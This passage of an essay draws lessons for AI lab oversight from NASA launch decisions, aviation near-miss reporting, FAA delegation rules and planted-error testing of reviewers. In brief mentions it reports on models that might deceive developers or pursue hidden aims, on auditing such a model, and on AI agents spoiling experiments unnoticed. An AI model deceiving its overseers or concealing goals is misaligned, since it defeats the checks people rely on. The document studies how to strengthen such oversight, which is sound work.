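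In late 2004 NASA gave its chief engineer a financially independent role in approving launches, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). This arrangement was tested in June 2006. Engineers thought that foam on Discovery's fuel tank could break off and damage the Shuttle, as foam had damaged Columbia, and NASA formally classified the risk as unacceptable. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reports that the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both signed the flight certificate as "no-go." NASA's administrator, Mike Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew of a damaged Shuttle could wait for rescue on the space station. O'Connor and Scolese added by hand that they did not object to launching on that basis. Discovery returned safely in July.

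A safe return doesn't prove Griffin was right, but he had heard the objection in full and took responsibility for overruling it. In 1986, the top two tiers of NASA's review never heard about the argument that took place the day before the launch. The new authority could not stop a launch alone, but it could force the administrator to decide.

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), NASA's safety panel now says such an authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and sustained support from leaders. The panel worried that staff losses and uncertain budgets would make effective oversight harder to maintain.

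AI labs have adopted parts of this remedy. Since 2024, a safety committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a release. In 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can halt a release and that directors may not weigh shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions. This is close to what the Board wanted for NASA. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint most of the company's board, but the trust does not approve releases.

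Employees of AI labs also commonly own shares in them, so a safety officer may profit from a release they ought to stop, whereas NASA's engineers had no ownership stake in the Shuttle. A lab could fix this by giving its safety authority a separate budget and paying the authority's staff in a way that does not depend on releases. The authority would also need the power to halt a model's use inside the company, since an unreleased model can still influence how its successor is built.

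### Burden of proof on those who want to proceed

During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the wing that foam had hit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Foam had struck earlier Shuttles without destroying one, and managers took this as evidence that foam strikes were harmless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that operations "must be proved safe, rather than the other way around." Under that rule, a lack of past accidents is not enough to justify going ahead.

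NASA has followed the rule unevenly since then. In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without solving the underlying problem. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes an investigation based on 66 interviews. Much as Robert Lund had said about Challenger, some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

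The old habit had come back twenty years after Columbia, but this time it didn't determine the outcome. NASA sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned months later on another spacecraft. Another thruster failed during Starliner's return, leaving only one to control movement in the same direction. NASA's safety panel said a fault on the way home had confirmed "the wisdom of the decision," according to The Spokesman-Review.

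AI labs have accepted the burden of proving safety for some dangers. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026. Barkett and colleagues want labs to bear this burden at every stage of a release, with fresh evidence for each new generation of models.

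It is hard to decide what would count as proof. Engineers can fire a thruster on a test stand, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developers. A strict rule might therefore block every model, while a loose one would let a lab offer whatever evidence it already had, as the Shuttle's booster program did in 1980. Labs could avoid some of this by having people outside the product team write down, before the tests begin, which results would stop the release. If the lab changed those criteria after seeing the results, there would be a record of the change. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify its evaluations in detail in advance, but doing so for a single model a few weeks before testing should be easier.

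### Written objections that require an answer

NASA's technical authorities oversee a procedure for formal dissent, which *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (NASA, 2023) defines as a substantive disagreement important enough for higher-level managers to review and decide. A dissent can rise through successive levels to the administrator. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, someone who says "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" has not dissented. A dissenter must have a sound reason, believe the matter deserves a higher review, and ask for one on the record.

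This high bar keeps the number of dissents small enough for managers to answer each one. Requiring managers to answer a dissent matters more than requiring it to be in writing. Leon Ray put his doubts about the booster joint in writing in 1977, and the Shuttle kept flying with that joint until its failure destroyed Challenger. If managers must answer an objection before they can proceed, a weaker check is less likely to become the standard by default.

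NASA says dissents have led to safer decisions in many cases, but it is not a neutral judge of its own procedure. Investigators have been more critical. NASA already had an anonymous safety reporting system before the loss of Columbia, but engineers' emails about the foam never reached the managers running the mission. During the Starliner flight, one person said that opposing the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill." The Navy's reactor program handles silence better because it requires managers to examine the case critically themselves when nobody dissents.

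Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers. The company must update anyone who files a report monthly and brief its directors every quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI already had internal channels. These channels suit someone who suspects misconduct or serious danger, but few researchers would use one to report a badly designed experiment.

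Anthropic came closer to NASA's procedure in October 2025, when it published an assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with critical reviews by an internal team and by METR. A lab could make this routine by requiring every safety assessment to include the staff's objections and a reply to each. AI reviewers would complicate the rule because they can produce hundreds of objections, as curl's maintainers discovered. The lab could require a reply to an AI's objection only after a person has read it and put their name to it.

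### Near misses that nobody notices

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, fills that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the information. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally will not fine them or suspend their license. People trust the system partly because NASA has no power to punish them, and they have sent it more than two million reports.

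Nobody knows how many crashes the system has prevented. People choose what to report, so the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is. The system also relies on others to act on the reports. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American captain filed a report calling the 737 MAX's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient," but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

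An organization can also avoid calling an event a near miss. NASA did not declare a mishap or a close call when Starliner's thrusters failed. Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* reports panel member Charlie Precourt's view that this left people unsure for far too long about who owned the risk and who could make decisions. NASA finally gave the flight its most serious mishap classification in February 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

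Each report in the aviation system starts with a person noticing a problem. The United crew knew they had nearly hit a mountain. If an AI agent spoils an experiment and the score still goes up, perhaps no one will notice. But labs can keep transcripts of their agents' work and search them for near misses, as Anthropic has done. Agents can also report problems themselves, although in Vaid's experiments only some did.

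AI labs also lack a neutral body to receive reports. In 2025 leading labs agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but they fund the Forum. State laws require companies to report serious incidents to governments that can fine them. Neither arrangement gives an engineer at one lab a protected way to warn other labs about an embarrassing mistake. Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous, no-fault system modeled on aviation's. This would help once labs had found their near misses, but it could not reveal an experiment that everyone had misread, because nobody would know to report it.

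### Limits on delegated checking

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, tightening the rules that had let Boeing's employees approve parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA. Under the act, the FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate the review of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. That rule would have required the FAA to check Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would deal with MCAS.

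The law has had limited success so far. An expert panel it created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. Better rules for approving designs could not have prevented the Alaska Airlines blowout a month earlier, which happened because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts.

The FAA can also take delegated work back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of the job in September 2025, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's employees issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

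A regulator can take back delegated work only if it has enough experts to do it. SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency's limited involvement in Starliner had left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. AI labs have no regulator that approves their models, so there is no delegation of official approval work for a law to limit.

Labs do, however, delegate checks to AI systems, and they could borrow two of the FAA's rules. A person could examine the assumptions behind an important safety test before an AI reviewer checks the rest. People and AI reviewers could also alternate batches of similar work, so the lab could compare their findings. Alternating would also keep enough people in practice to take the job back.

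### Errors planted on purpose

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested estimating how many bugs remain in a program by adding some deliberately. Suppose a lab plants 20 errors in a collection of code, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewers caught three-quarters of the planted errors. If they also caught three-quarters of the real ones, there were 40 real errors, and 10 remain.

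estimated real errors = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40

The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewers caught only half of the real errors, there were 60, and 30 remain. In 2014 René Just and colleagues compared automatically generated bugs with 357 real bugs in Java programs and found that common kinds of artificial bug were reasonable stand-ins for 73 percent of the real ones. The rest included mistakes that the usual methods of planting bugs do not reproduce.

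Airports test screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. When a screener flags one, the machine shows that it was a test. These tests measure how well screeners read images but show little about the rest of the checkpoint. In 2015, undercover investigators carried mock weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, a pat-down missed a fake explosive taped to an investigator's back. Testing programs can also deteriorate. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration's data from its X-ray image tests were incomplete.

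Yearly trials with planted errors could show an AI lab that its reviewers are getting worse, but only if it plants enough of them. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors one year, and their true catch rate then falls to 80 percent. A standard statistical test would detect the fall only about 60 percent of the time with 100 planted errors a year, but about 95 percent of the time with 300. For the team of ten reviewers described earlier, which reads 100 changes a day, 300 planted errors would make up little more than 1 percent of the year's reading. Each reviewer would see one every eight or nine working days, which might also help them stay alert.

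AI companies already use planted errors in research. When OpenAI trained CriticGPT, it paid people to insert bugs into model-written code, so it knew what a reviewer ought to find. In March 2025, Anthropic described a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, and the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Four months later, Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same problem in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when the researchers pooled many investigations. These experiments tested ways of examining a model, so a lab would need a separate trial, with mistakes hidden in ordinary projects, to learn how much its everyday reviewers catch.

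Someone in charge has to approve such a trial and make sure that every planted error is removed afterwards. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to Linux maintainers without their permission. When this became widely known in 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university. A lab can get permission more easily because it owns the code, but it would still need to keep a list of the planted errors where neither the reviewers nor their AI assistants could read it.

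### Can a lab follow every procedure and still fail?

Barkett and colleagues argue that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift into disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. A lab that adopted all six remedies might become more confident without becoming safer.

Good evidence for this concern comes from Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident of 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that serious problems persisted there despite formal compliance, because the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge." In 2008, for example, the Fukushima plant's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach almost 16 meters at a site designed for less than six. It asked an engineering society to study the method further, and had not built higher defenses when the tsunami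 hit.

An outside task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met the intent of the Columbia inquiry's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef, but dissenters still met resistance during the later Starliner flight. Borrowed remedies can also use up money that would do more good elsewhere. Additional observations from the task group, also published by SpaceRef, suggest that NASA may have been wrong to endorse all the recommendations before comparing them with other ways to reduce risk.

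Barkett and colleagues want labs to change who holds power, for example by giving the safety team managers who do not answer for the release date. They do not conclude that labs should give up on procedures, but they think new rules alone would leave the old pressures in place. The 2006 launch supports their view to some extent. NASA's reforms did not stop Griffin from going ahead, but they forced a decision on a matter that might once have passed unnoticed at a lower level.

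A lab can also plant errors to measure whether a check works. If its reviewers miss 40 of 100 planted errors, filing every form and holding every meeting will not change that result. The lab could still cheat by planting easy errors or warning its reviewers. An outside group could make this much harder by choosing the errors, keeping the dates secret and publishing the results.
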